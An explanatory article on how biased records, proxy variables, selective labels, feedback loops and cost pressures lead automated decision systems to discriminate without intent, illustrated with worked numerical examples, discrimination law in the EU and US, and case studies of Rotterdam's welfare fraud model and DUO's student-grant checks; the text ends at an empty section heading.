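# How feedback loops, biased data and money incentives make automated decision systems discriminate without intent

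## Automated decision systems and discrimination without intent

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or places, or ranks cases for a human to decide. Welfare offices use these systems to choose whose claims to investigate, banks to approve or refuse loans, and police forces to decide where to send patrols. Some of these systems treat certain groups worse than others, often without anyone who built or ran them intending it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) collects cases from criminal justice, health care, welfare and job placement, and traces the problem to developers usually tuning their models for accuracy and efficiency while the public also expects fairness. Three causes recur in the research. Past records reflect human prejudice, a system's decisions affect the data used for its later decisions, and organisations set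 revenue or savings goals that burden some groups more than others.

An automated decision system can use simple software, and a human can still make the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, the rules cover systems that replace or assist human judgment, including those that only show an officer a score. They therefore cover a program that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction, but not one that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation requires it, since that decision involves no judgment.

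There are good reasons to set the scope this broadly. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out that officials may follow a computer's recommendation because it looks rational or because following it reduces their responsibility. A flag can also matter before anyone acts on it. In a case about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, a Dutch court found that a risk report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the person it named, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025).

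### One claim, from application to record

An invented city pays housing benefit to 2,000 people and can check 300 claims a year. The 2,000 claimants are the population. The city holds inputs on each claimant, such as income, household size, time at the current address and number of unanswered letters. An input that carries information about a protected trait is a proxy variable. Language skill, for instance, is a proxy for ethnicity, so data that includes it still carries information about ethnicity even if the city deletes the ethnicity column.

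The city also needs past cases with recorded outcomes. The outcome that a model learns to predict is called the label, and here it is "incorrect claim found". Investigators assign this label, and they miss things and make errors. A label is often also a proxy label, meaning that it stands in for what people care about, as arrests stand in for crime. Here the label stands in for fraud, but many incorrect claims are honest mistakes.

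Training searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label in past cases. The resulting model turns a new claimant's inputs into a score. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this score as R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for someone with inputs X. Suppose a cleaner with irregular hours gets a score of 0.31. If the model is well calibrated, an investigator would mark the claims of about 31 in every 100 people with that score as incorrect.

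A score leads to action only once somebody picks a threshold, the value above which the system flags a case. In this city the budget determines the threshold. It covers 300 investigations, and 300 claimants score above 0.25, so the threshold is set at 0.25 and the cleaner's file goes to an investigator. Raji and colleagues call this sorting into "high risk" and "low risk" the assessment, and distinguish it from the decision that follows. The organisation's own rules, which can be tight or loose, connect the two.

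The investigator then opens the file, perhaps stops the payments, and records a result, which the city may use next year to train a new model. The 1,700 people whom the system did not flag have no recorded result. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that the organisation learns outcomes only for cases that received a certain decision. Raji and colleagues give the example of a defendant held in jail before trial, where the court never finds out whether she would have turned up if released.

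Each of the three causes has its own place in this chain:

- Prejudice enters through the inputs and labels, because officials' past suspicions helped determine what they wrote down. Some of those suspicions are implicit bias, automatic associations with a social group that a person may not endorse.
- A feedback loop runs from the decision back to the data, because whom the city checks this year determines what it can learn about next year.
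- Money acts mainly on the objective, the quantity that the organisation wants to maximise or minimise, and through it on the choice of label and threshold.

### Four ways to measure unequal treatment

The 2,000 claimants in this example fall into two groups of 1,000. Each group has 100 incorrect claims, so both have a base rate (the true share with the outcome that the model predicts) of 10%. The system flags 200 people in group A and 100 in group B.

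| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 100 | 100 |
| People flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 60 | 50 |
| Flagged wrongly | 140 | 50 |
| Selection rate: flagged ÷ all claimants | 20% | 10% |
| False positive rate: flagged wrongly ÷ people with correct claims | 15.6% | 5.6% |
| False discovery rate: flagged wrongly ÷ all flagged | 70% | 50% |
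| False positive share: flagged wrongly ÷ all claimants | 14% | 5% |

The last three rows all count the same wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals. The false positive rate is an honest claimant's risk of being flagged, which is 140 in 900 for group A and 50 in 900 for group B. The false discovery rate matters most to the investigator, who will find nothing wrong in seven out of ten flagged files from group A. The false positive share measures the burden on the whole group. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same denominator, since "70% wrongly flagged" and "14% wrongly flagged" can both be true of one system.

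The system works better on group A in one respect, since it catches 60 of the 100 incorrect claims there, compared with 50 in group B. But along with those ten extra catches, it investigates 90 more people with correct claims in group A than in group B.

Computer scientists have turned measures like these into fairness criteria, which Baumann sorts into three families. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, so that honest claimants face the same risk of being flagged in both groups and incorrect claims have the same chance of being detected. Sufficiency requires flagged claims to be equally likely to be incorrect in both groups, and the same for unflagged claims. Here that would require equal false discovery rates. The invented system fails all three criteria. Choosing which failure to fix first means judging which kind of inequality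 matters most, and the criteria generally cannot all be met at once when base rates differ between groups.

This table is unusually easy to interpret because the base rates are equal, so a real difference in incorrect claims cannot explain the gap. Suppose instead that group A had 200 incorrect claims and group B had 100, and that the system flagged exactly those 300 people. The selection rates would still be 20% and 10%, but the system would have flagged no one wrongly. Someone who saw only the selection rates could not distinguish this system from the one in the table, so unequal outcomes alone do not prove discrimination. A gap in false positive rates is better evidence, but different base rates can produce that gap too. If incorrect claims are more common in group A, honest people in that group may more often resemble, on paper, the people whose claims are wrong, and more of them will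 score above a common threshold.

Base rates can also mislead in the other direction, because organisations rarely observe them directly. Suppose again that each group has 100 incorrect claims, but that in past years inspectors checked a random half of group A's files and a random quarter of group B's. If they spotted every error in those files, they recorded 50 incorrect claims in group A and 25 in group B. An analyst who treats unchecked files as correct will conclude that group A errs twice as often, and a model that reproduces this false difference will look accurate when tested against the same records. Baumann points out that if the police are less likely to catch reoffenders from some groups, even a perfect prediction of recorded reoffending contains that error. Anyone who defends a system by saying that base rates differ therefore needs evidence that they do, and the system's own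 records may be the wrong source.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact in American law. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, contains the standard definitions. Direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary.

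*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between direct and indirect discrimination with a rule that bars anyone shorter than 1.70 metres from applying to join the police. The rule applies to everybody in the same way and does not mention sex, so it is not direct discrimination. But it excludes a large majority of women, which makes it indirect discrimination unless the police can justify it.

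A claim of indirect discrimination does not require proof that the rule's author disliked women, and an organisation cannot escape liability by showing that it meant no harm. On this view, the wrong is placing a burden on a group without sufficient reason, and the burden is just as heavy when the rule's author never thought about it. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) recounts that the US Supreme Court developed the concept for employment practices that excluded Black workers and had no demonstrable relation to the job, and that it held intent to be irrelevant. The European Court of Human Rights also holds that indirect discrimination "does not necessarily require a discriminatory intent", in a passage that Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes.

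The organisation can still justify the practice. Claimants from group A could present the gap in the table of rates as a reason to suspect discrimination, and the directive lets member states accept statistics as evidence. The burden of proof would then shift to the city. The city might have a strong answer, because checking claims is a legitimate aim and the system finds 110 incorrect claims in 300 checks, where a random draw would find about 30. The claimants might reply that another model would find nearly as many with a smaller gap. US employment law has a separate step for that reply, in which the plaintiff may show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Much of the argument therefore concerns what else the organisation could have done rather than what it wanted.

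Disparate treatment in US law requires discriminatory intent, but its rough EU counterpart, direct discrimination, requires no moral wrongdoing, as Weerts and colleagues stress. A European agency that feeds ethnic origin into a risk model can therefore discriminate directly without any hostile motive, and it then has almost no legal justification available. The same holds for some proxies that are inseparable from a protected trait, as pregnancy is from sex. In other cases, the line between direct and indirect discrimination is harder to draw. A Danish law, for example, aims to reduce public family housing in areas where, among other criteria, "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half the residents for five years, as the Court of Justice of the EU's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) explains. The European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU*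 news item on the ruling reports that such a law may constitute direct or indirect discrimination.

Both concepts leave gaps that matter for scoring systems. The EU directive covers social security but not differences of treatment based on nationality, and EU equality directives do not protect people from discrimination based on low income. Discrimination is also hard to detect. When a bank refuses a customer a loan through its website, she sees neither the reason nor other applicants' results, so she cannot notice a pattern.

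In the United States the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact altogether. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Interior, Transportation and Agriculture departments had followed by June 2026, according to a list by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and the health department did so in July, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has gone further in a legal opinion on employment, which holds that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional and that unequal effects may serve only as evidence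 of intentional discrimination. The Title VI changes do not free organisations from every claim based on a policy's effects, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* Lending also has its own rules. Still, intent now matters much more for someone whom a federally funded benefits system wrongly flags.

### Discrimination without a discriminator

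The idea that a computer system can discriminate without anyone intending it is older than modern machine learning. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set it out in 1996 in *Bias in Computer Systems*, which distinguishes three kinds of bias. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises them, preexisting bias has its roots in social institutions and practices, technical bias arises from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. Emergent bias is the furthest from deliberate discrimination, since a design that was harmless at release can become unfair once people use it in circumstances its designers did not foresee.

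Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that discrimination by systems that learn from data is almost always an unintended, emergent property of their use rather than a programmer's choice. A year earlier, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) had explained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission how this can happen in hiring. An employer who wants software to find "good" workers must first define "good" as something measurable, and some definitions will hurt a protected group more than others. The examples from which the software learns may reflect past prejudice or include too few people from some groups. The available details may also be too coarse. For example, using a university's reputation as a measure of skill can hide able candidates who studied elsewhere.

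The last difficulty Barocas and Selbst raised is that a useful predictor can also be a proxy for a protected trait. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, distance can also be a good guide to race. Evolv dropped the variable, but other firms kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track a protected trait before its use becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it anyway.

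They also considered deliberate misuse, in which an employer could search for obscure proxies to hide prejudice. They reasoned that discrimination in hiring is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from going to that expense, and they expected unintentional discrimination to be far more common. This was a judgment about incentives in 2015, and they offered no count of cases to support it.

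Barocas and Selbst thought disparate impact law was the best hope for people harmed by unintentional discrimination, but a weak one. A US employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and evidence that a test predicts job performance strongly supports that defense. Because data mining is designed to find predictors, the law can deal more easily with models that are "not good enough", whose errors a plaintiff may be able to expose, than with those that are "too good" and accurately reproduce an existing inequality. They added that when discrimination emerges from the process without anyone choosing it, its source can be unusually hard to find or to explain to a court.

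## How human prejudice enters the data

A model that learns from past decisions can reproduce the prejudice of the people who made them. Some of that prejudice may be implicit bias, such as an automatic association between a social group and dishonesty. The psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji set out the theory in 1995, arguing that past experience can influence people's judgment of a group without their noticing. Someone who sincerely believes in equality may therefore still treat the group's members with more suspicion. Explicit bias, by contrast, consists of attitudes a person knowingly holds and could report.

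People cannot report associations they are unaware of, so psychologists measure them indirectly. The best-known instrument is the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. Participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, Black faces share a key with unpleasant words and White faces with pleasant ones. Another round reverses the pairing. Someone who sorts faster with the first pairing receives a score that indicates an automatic preference for White people.

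Psychologists disagree about how well these scores predict behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2009 and found an average correlation of about 0.27 with behaviour, judgments and physiological reactions. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues looked only at studies of race and ethnicity and found a correlation of about 0.15, so the scores account for roughly 2% of the variation in what people did. Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed 492 studies in 2019 and found that procedures that changed people's scores did not produce matching changes in their behaviour.

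Defenders of the test reply that small effects add up when they reach many people, or the same person many times. Keith Payne and colleagues argued in 2017 that implicit bias is better understood as a property of places than of individuals, because an individual's score fluctuates while the average for a city or region stays fairly stable. This version of the theory fits scoring systems best, because a training set pools thousands of decisions by many officials. Individual quirks tend to cancel out, while a tendency that most of the officials share remains. A test score cannot establish whether they do share one.

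Statistical bias, a systematic gap between a measurement and the truth, can leave traces in a data set similar to those of prejudice. A faulty income register, for example, can have it without anyone being prejudiced. Prejudice can also be open. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that the Dutch tax authority's fraud register contained entries about people's "non-Western appearance". Accurate records can also show inequality. If employers pay one group less, correct loan records may show that group missing more payments, and more careful record-keeping will not change that.

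### Labels, samples and proxies

Prejudice can enter a model through its labels when the recorded outcome is an official's judgment. Suppose inspectors review 200 benefit claims with unclear paperwork, 100 from each of two groups, and 20 claims in each group are actually wrong. The inspectors give group B the benefit of the doubt more often, and record 30 incorrect claims in group A and 20 in group B. A model trained on these records will rate unclear claims from group A as one and a half times as risky. Testing the model against the same inspectors' records will not reveal the mistake. Arrest records have the same weakness. An organisation may also prefer a particular label for financial reasons.

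The choice of people in the training data can mislead a model even when every label is correct. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, gives the example of a city that selects women for checks mainly through anonymous tips and men through sweeps of particular groups. Suppose such a city checks 100 women after tips and finds 40 incorrect claims, then checks 100 men in a sweep and finds 20. Random checks would have found 20 in each group. The model will learn that women are twice as risky, although the difference comes entirely from how the city selected them.

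This error arises when the city selects people to check based on suspicion and does so differently for different groups, or when an analyst counts everyone left unchecked as honest. Checking one group more often does not cause the error by itself. If the city checked 500 women and 100 men, all drawn at random, it would estimate both rates correctly on average, though less precisely for men.

Proxy variables are the last way prejudice enters the data, and they are why deleting a protected trait is such a weak remedy. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 10% of the claims in each group are wrong. Officials have read group A's files less generously and marked 20% of them as incorrect, compared with 10% of group B's. The city deletes the group column and trains a model on language skill alone, which in this example is unrelated to whether a claim is wrong.

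| Language skill | Group A | Group B | Marked incorrect | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 800 | 200 | 160 + 20 = 180 | 0.18 |
| Strong | 200 | 800 | 40 + 80 = 120 | 0.12 |

With the group column, the model would have scored everyone in group A at 0.20 and everyone in group B at 0.10. Without it, the average score is 0.168 in group A and 0.132 in group B, which shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 3.6. But if the city checks everyone who scores above 0.15, it will still check 80% of group A and 20% of group B, although both groups make errors equally often. Because the column was deleted, the city will no longer check 200 people in group A who have strong language skills, but it will now check 200 people in group B who have weak ones.

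Deleting language skill as well would end the disparity here, because the model has no other input. A real system may have hundreds of inputs, and neighbourhood, schooling and household size can together reveal much of what the city removed. Some of these inputs also help predict real errors, so each deletion may make the system less accurate.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years obtaining the code, the model and the training data. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but accidentally left real records in the source code of some charts it sent.

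The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' assessments, some of which included comments on a person's physical appearance. It ran these through 500 decision trees. In each tree, the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the recipient is female, lead to a number. Each tree corrects errors left by earlier trees, and their combined result is a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked all recipients, treated the top tenth as high risk, and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some had to hand over bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small mistakes led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of benefits altogether.

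The training data came from past investigations, and the label "fraud" covered unintentional violations as well as deliberate ones. The city had chosen some of the people investigated at random, and others through anonymous tips, investigations of particular groups, or the model itself. About half the people in the data carried the fraud label, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher.

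According to internal documents, the model was only 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of checks that find a violation, and random checks find one in 21 files out of 100, the model would find one in about 32. That is an improvement, but the other 68 investigations would still find no violation. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing".

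To test how a trait affected the score, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They changed everyone's gender to male in one copy and female in the other, and changed the other inputs as little as possible. The model then scored each person twice, so any difference between the two scores came from gender. They repeated the test with other traits. Having weak rather than strong Dutch language skills made people about 2.2 times as likely to count as high risk, and being a woman rather than a man made them 1.25 times as likely.

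The women in the data scored only 0.01 higher than the men on average, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when the journalists changed gender alone, because other differences between the men and women had hidden part of the effect. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor was only 1.09 when the journalists gave everyone one child. Most of the over-representation came from things that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The journalists also changed several traits together. When they made everyone in the data a migrant mother, people were more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as when they made everyone a single Dutch man.

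Caseworkers' notes could also reflect people's language skills. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude", and the missing comment slightly raised the score of one test profile, a young migrant worker. Caseworkers also often judged that people who had not passed the language requirement would take a long time to find a job. Deleting every language column would not have removed either pattern from the data.

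The test measured how the model used a trait, but not whether that use was justified. Lighthouse Reports had the inputs but not the fraud labels, so it could not compare the model's accuracy across groups. For example, it could not calculate whether honest women were more likely to be flagged than honest men, or whether the same score meant the same chance of a violation for both. Some of the gap for people with weak Dutch may have reflected more mistakes on their forms, and some may have been error carried into the data by earlier investigators who had scrutinized them more closely. Some of the artificial people were also implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child, but a second run on synthetic data gave mostly similar results.

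Two of the possible routes, the unrepresentative sample and the language proxies, are well documented. Prejudiced labels remain a possibility, because Lighthouse Reports did not know whether caseworkers had discriminated.

Rotterdam could have noticed the disparities earlier. Its code included a script that tested whether groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city changed the model's inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and said it had found bias it could not eliminate. It also concluded that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

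Van Schie and colleagues examine an earlier step, the choice of what to record. They trace several inputs about motherhood, household composition and past partners to an older suspicion of single migrant mothers in Dutch welfare policy. They attribute the result to beliefs widely shared in organisations and in Dutch culture rather than to biased individuals. This history helps explain why officials thought such details worth collecting. It explains less about how much each detail counted, because that was determined from the labels during training.

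### DUO's student grants

DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, is a harder case because its system did not learn from data at all. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and between 2012 and 2023 DUO used a fixed formula to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), whose title means "preventing bias", gives the formula:

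Risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depended on the type of education and ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students at the lowest vocational levels. This factor alone made the score of a student at those levels 50% higher than a university student's. R2 combined the student's age with the distance to the parents' address. R3 was an adjustment based on the student's age and how long they had lived away from home.

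Officials chose these criteria around 2010 using experience, what they called common sense, and a search by hand for patterns in lists of students. The formula rested partly on data, since its weights came from an analysis of 934 students, but DUO did not document how it selected those students or calculated the weights. If officials selected students they already suspected, the handwritten formula could contain the same sampling bias as a trained model.

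Later random samples only partly supported the criteria. The samples covered 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and fewer than 4% had misused the grant, about 14 students in the larger sample. Algorithm Audit found too little evidence to justify using age or type of education. Some distance categories, including living within a kilometre of one's parents, did have a statistically significant association with misuse.

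DUO held no data on ethnicity or migration background, so nobody could measure the effect on migrants until Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to follow 248,650 students through the 2014 checks. Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely to be rated high-risk and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. They were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse.

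Education level and distance from parents acted as proxies for a non-European background. Students with this background made up 63.3% of those at the lowest vocational levels but 13.2% of university students, and they more often lived near their parents. The formula also treated younger students as riskier, which favoured this group because they were older on average, but this did not offset the other two criteria.

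Most of the disparity, however, arose when DUO employees went through the formula's ranked lists and chose whom to check. Among students the formula had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. By 2019, when mostly vocational students received the grant, the formula rated students with a non-European background high risk slightly less often than those of Dutch origin, partly because many in the first group fell into an "unknown" category when DUO had no address for their parents. Employees still selected the non-European group 3.6 times as often.

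Implicit bias could explain this, particularly as the lists showed students' names, but the employees' written instructions may also have contributed. Employees had to look for students registered near their parents, although the formula had already counted distance. In 2014, students in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average and a chance of a visit 8.3 times the average. The instructions also exempted student houses, which would shift checks towards migrants if fewer migrants lived in them. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but it did not investigate why the manual selection was so uneven.

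In DUO's defence, its checks found misuse far more often than random ones did, in 38.9% of cases in 2014 compared with 3.6%. Based on the totals in the addendum, about 40% of visits to students with a non-European background found no misuse, compared with about 83% of visits to everyone else. By this measure, the false discovery rate, DUO had better grounds for visiting the group that it visited most.

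That does not prove that the group misused the grant more often. The selection may have been better at finding misuse in some groups than in others. Investigators may also have judged similar homes differently, which Algorithm Audit could not examine. The random samples were too small to compare the groups. A low false discovery rate also does not make up for visits to innocent people being three times as common in one group.

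After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked whether the formula discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. It does not appear to have considered indirect discrimination. The criteria had been public since 2012, yet Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO of possible bias in them. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria. A state commission later concluded that DUO had not looked hard enough at alternatives, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

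Holstege and colleagues also asked whether auditors could have spotted the problem without data on origin. Their tool groups people with similar characteristics into clusters and looks for clusters that the system treats unusually. The cluster with the most high-risk ratings contained many vocational students living near their parents, which matched the pattern in the official statistics. Such a tool can point auditors to a cluster, but someone still has to recognise which protected group it resembles.

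### Associations in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train them to avoid openly prejudiced statements. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether stereotypes remain after this training by adapting the Implicit Association Test into written prompts. One prompt, reproduced in Jessica's *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), lists words such as "home", "wedding" and "management", and the model must write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one.

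Bai and colleagues found that eight models that did well on standard bias tests still produced stereotyped word pairings, such as women with the home and men with the office. They also had the models make related decisions about two people, such as which should lead which activity, and the pairings predicted these decisions. This partly answers an objection to the human test, because researchers could check directly whether a model's associations predicted its choices.

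However, the prompts force the model to write one of two names. This may reveal a preference that would make no difference when a model assesses a single file, as many welfare systems do. The results are more relevant to tasks that compare people, such as ranking job applicants. The study also tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its figures do not describe current ones.

Stereotypes in the training text may not be the only source of bias. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly assign jobs to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. After early results, the models began to favour certain groups for certain jobs, and then gave the other groups too few chances to show they were equally able. Because the groups were invented, the training text could not have contained stereotypes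 about them. Removing old prejudices from a model would therefore not guarantee fair decisions once it starts learning from its own choices.

### Does "implicit bias" add anything to "biased records"?

A sceptic could say that the officials' psychology is irrelevant. A model given the same records will produce the same scores whether the officials behind them acted on unconscious associations, open hostility or a badly written instruction. The objection is stronger for language models, because they have no sincere belief in equality for a hidden association to contradict. "Implicit" therefore describes only how researchers measured the bias.

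Researchers can measure a model's effects without knowing whether prejudice shaped its data. Lighthouse Reports, for example, could test Rotterdam's model without knowing what any caseworker had thought. When the cause of the bias is unknown, it is also safer to call the records biased than to call the people who made them prejudiced, because nobody has measured those people's state of mind.

The cause matters more when an organisation tries to fix the problem. If officials react to foreign-sounding names, hiding the names should help, and Algorithm Audit suggested that DUO consider this. If officials are instructed to look for students who live near their parents, hiding names would do little, and DUO would have to rewrite the instruction. Correcting a skewed sample requires random checks. Training staff to recognise their implicit bias would fix neither the instruction nor the sample, and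 Forscher's review gives little reason to expect much from it even where implicit bias is the cause.

Implicit bias is most useful as a testable hypothesis about a particular step in a decision. If it affects that step, disparities should be larger where officials have to use their judgment than where a bank statement settles the matter. An agency could test this by giving its officials identical files under different names and comparing their decisions. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran a similar test on American employers in the early 2000s, and found that applications with typically White names received about 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. The experiment could not show whether the employers knew they were treating the names differently.

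## What a feedback loop is, and when it makes bias worse

Rotterdam trained its welfare model partly on people the model itself had picked for investigation. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's decisions change the people or data that its later decisions depend on.

A feedback loop forms when a decision affects something that the system uses later. Retraining a model does not create a loop by itself. If a city updated its fraud model every year from a random sample of claims, last year's decisions would not affect which claims entered the sample. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this an open-loop system, provided the decisions do not change the claimants either.

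### Five kinds of loop

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops in them by what the decision changes:

- In a sampling loop, decisions change who takes part. Voice assistants have understood non-native speakers less well than native speakers. If the non-native speakers give up on the product, the company collects recordings mostly from native speakers, and the next version may be even worse for everyone else.
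- In an individual loop, decisions change what people are like. Microsoft Research gives the hypothetical example of a university that admits students who score above 1400 on a test. In one group, students who score above 1200 are already qualified, but those below 1400 have little reason to keep studying because the university will reject them anyway. The next year fewer of them are qualified, and the university raises its threshold to 1500.
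- In a feature loop, decisions change what the system records about people. A video site uses viewing time to judge what someone likes, but viewing time also depends on what the site recommended. The record can change even if the person's tastes do not.
- In an outcome loop, decisions change the event that the model predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The loop closes if the bank then uses that default to train or test a model.
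- In a machine-learning model loop, decisions determine which cases enter the training data. A hiring program, for instance, learns about the job performance only of people whom the employer hired.

One system can contain several of these loops, and they need different remedies. Sampling and model loops can leave a group under-represented in the data, which new data about that group could correct. Feature and outcome loops can make the records a worse measure of what people are like. An individual loop can create a real difference between groups, so even perfect records would show one group as less qualified. The university in the example would need to change its threshold or help the students, because better test data would still show the gap.

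### Selective labels

The model loop arises from selective labels, which means that no outcome is recorded for some people, such as claimants who aren't checked or defendants who are jailed. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

The missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether a new system would do better than the old one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. The company could check the repayment record to see who was right when loan officers had approved an applicant whom the program would have refused. But when the officers had refused someone the program would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. Of 100 such applicants, anywhere from none to all might have defaulted if given loans.

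An analyst could estimate the missing outcomes from similar people who did get loans. But the officers may have refused some applicants because of things they noticed and did not write down, and then the two groups would be similar only in the recorded data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, so the lenient judge's records contain outcomes missing from the stricter judge's. D'Amour discusses a newer method that combines records from two decision processes to narrow the range of possible answers further. Neither method can show what would have happened to people everyone refused.

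Selective labels affect lenders and inspectors in opposite ways. A lender that wrongly distrusts a group makes few loans to that group, and so collects little evidence that could correct the mistake. A benefits office with the same mistaken distrust checks the group more often and collects plenty of evidence, but whether this corrects the mistake depends on how the office uses it.

### Three ways to use the same records

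Suppose a city has two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an error. The city checks 200 randomly chosen people in group A and 100 in group B. On average, it records 20 errors in group A and 10 in group B. It can make 300 checks again next year, and could divide them between the groups by one of three rules.

| Rule for next year | Checks in A and B | Errors recorded | People with correct claims checked |
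|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded errors | 200 and 100 | 20 and 10 | 180 and 90 |
| All to the group with more recorded errors | 300 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 270 and 0 |
| In proportion to errors per person checked | 150 and 150 | 15 and 15 | 135 and 135 |

The proportional rule keeps the original imbalance every year. Sending every check to the group with more recorded errors makes the imbalance total. Allocating checks by errors found per check removes it, because the city finds an error in 10% of checks in both groups. All three rules start from the same records and find 30 errors a year, so the city would find no more errors by treating group A worse.

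The proportional rule looks harmless here only because both groups have the same error rate. If 20% of group B's claims contained errors, the city would find 20 errors in each group in the first year and split its checks evenly in the second. It would then find 15 errors in group A and 30 in group B, so it would split the third year's checks 100 to 200 and the fourth year's 60 to 240. Group B would eventually receive almost all the checks, although its error rate is only twice as high. Even when the rates are equal, chance can shift checks towards one group. Researchers study this effect in predictive policing with a model of coloured balls in an urn.

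Counting errors per check works only if the city selects people in the same way within each group and keeps checking both groups. If it checked no one in group B for a year, it could not calculate a new rate for that group.

Simulations by Pagan and colleagues also show that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias. One simulated website began with 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size. Users left if the site did not recommend a certain item to them, and new users were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. The group that was less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In another simulation, the site began by underestimating one group's interest, but its recommendations produced new and accurate information about those users, and the error almost disappeared. Because the users were invented, the simulations cannot show which result is most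 common in practice.

How biased a system looks can also depend on when someone measures it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared crime forecasting methods in a simulation of Baltimore. The PredPol program was generally fairer and more accurate on average than the alternatives, but its bias grew faster on most measures. A short trial could therefore favour a system that does worse in the long run.

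### Stable models and good models

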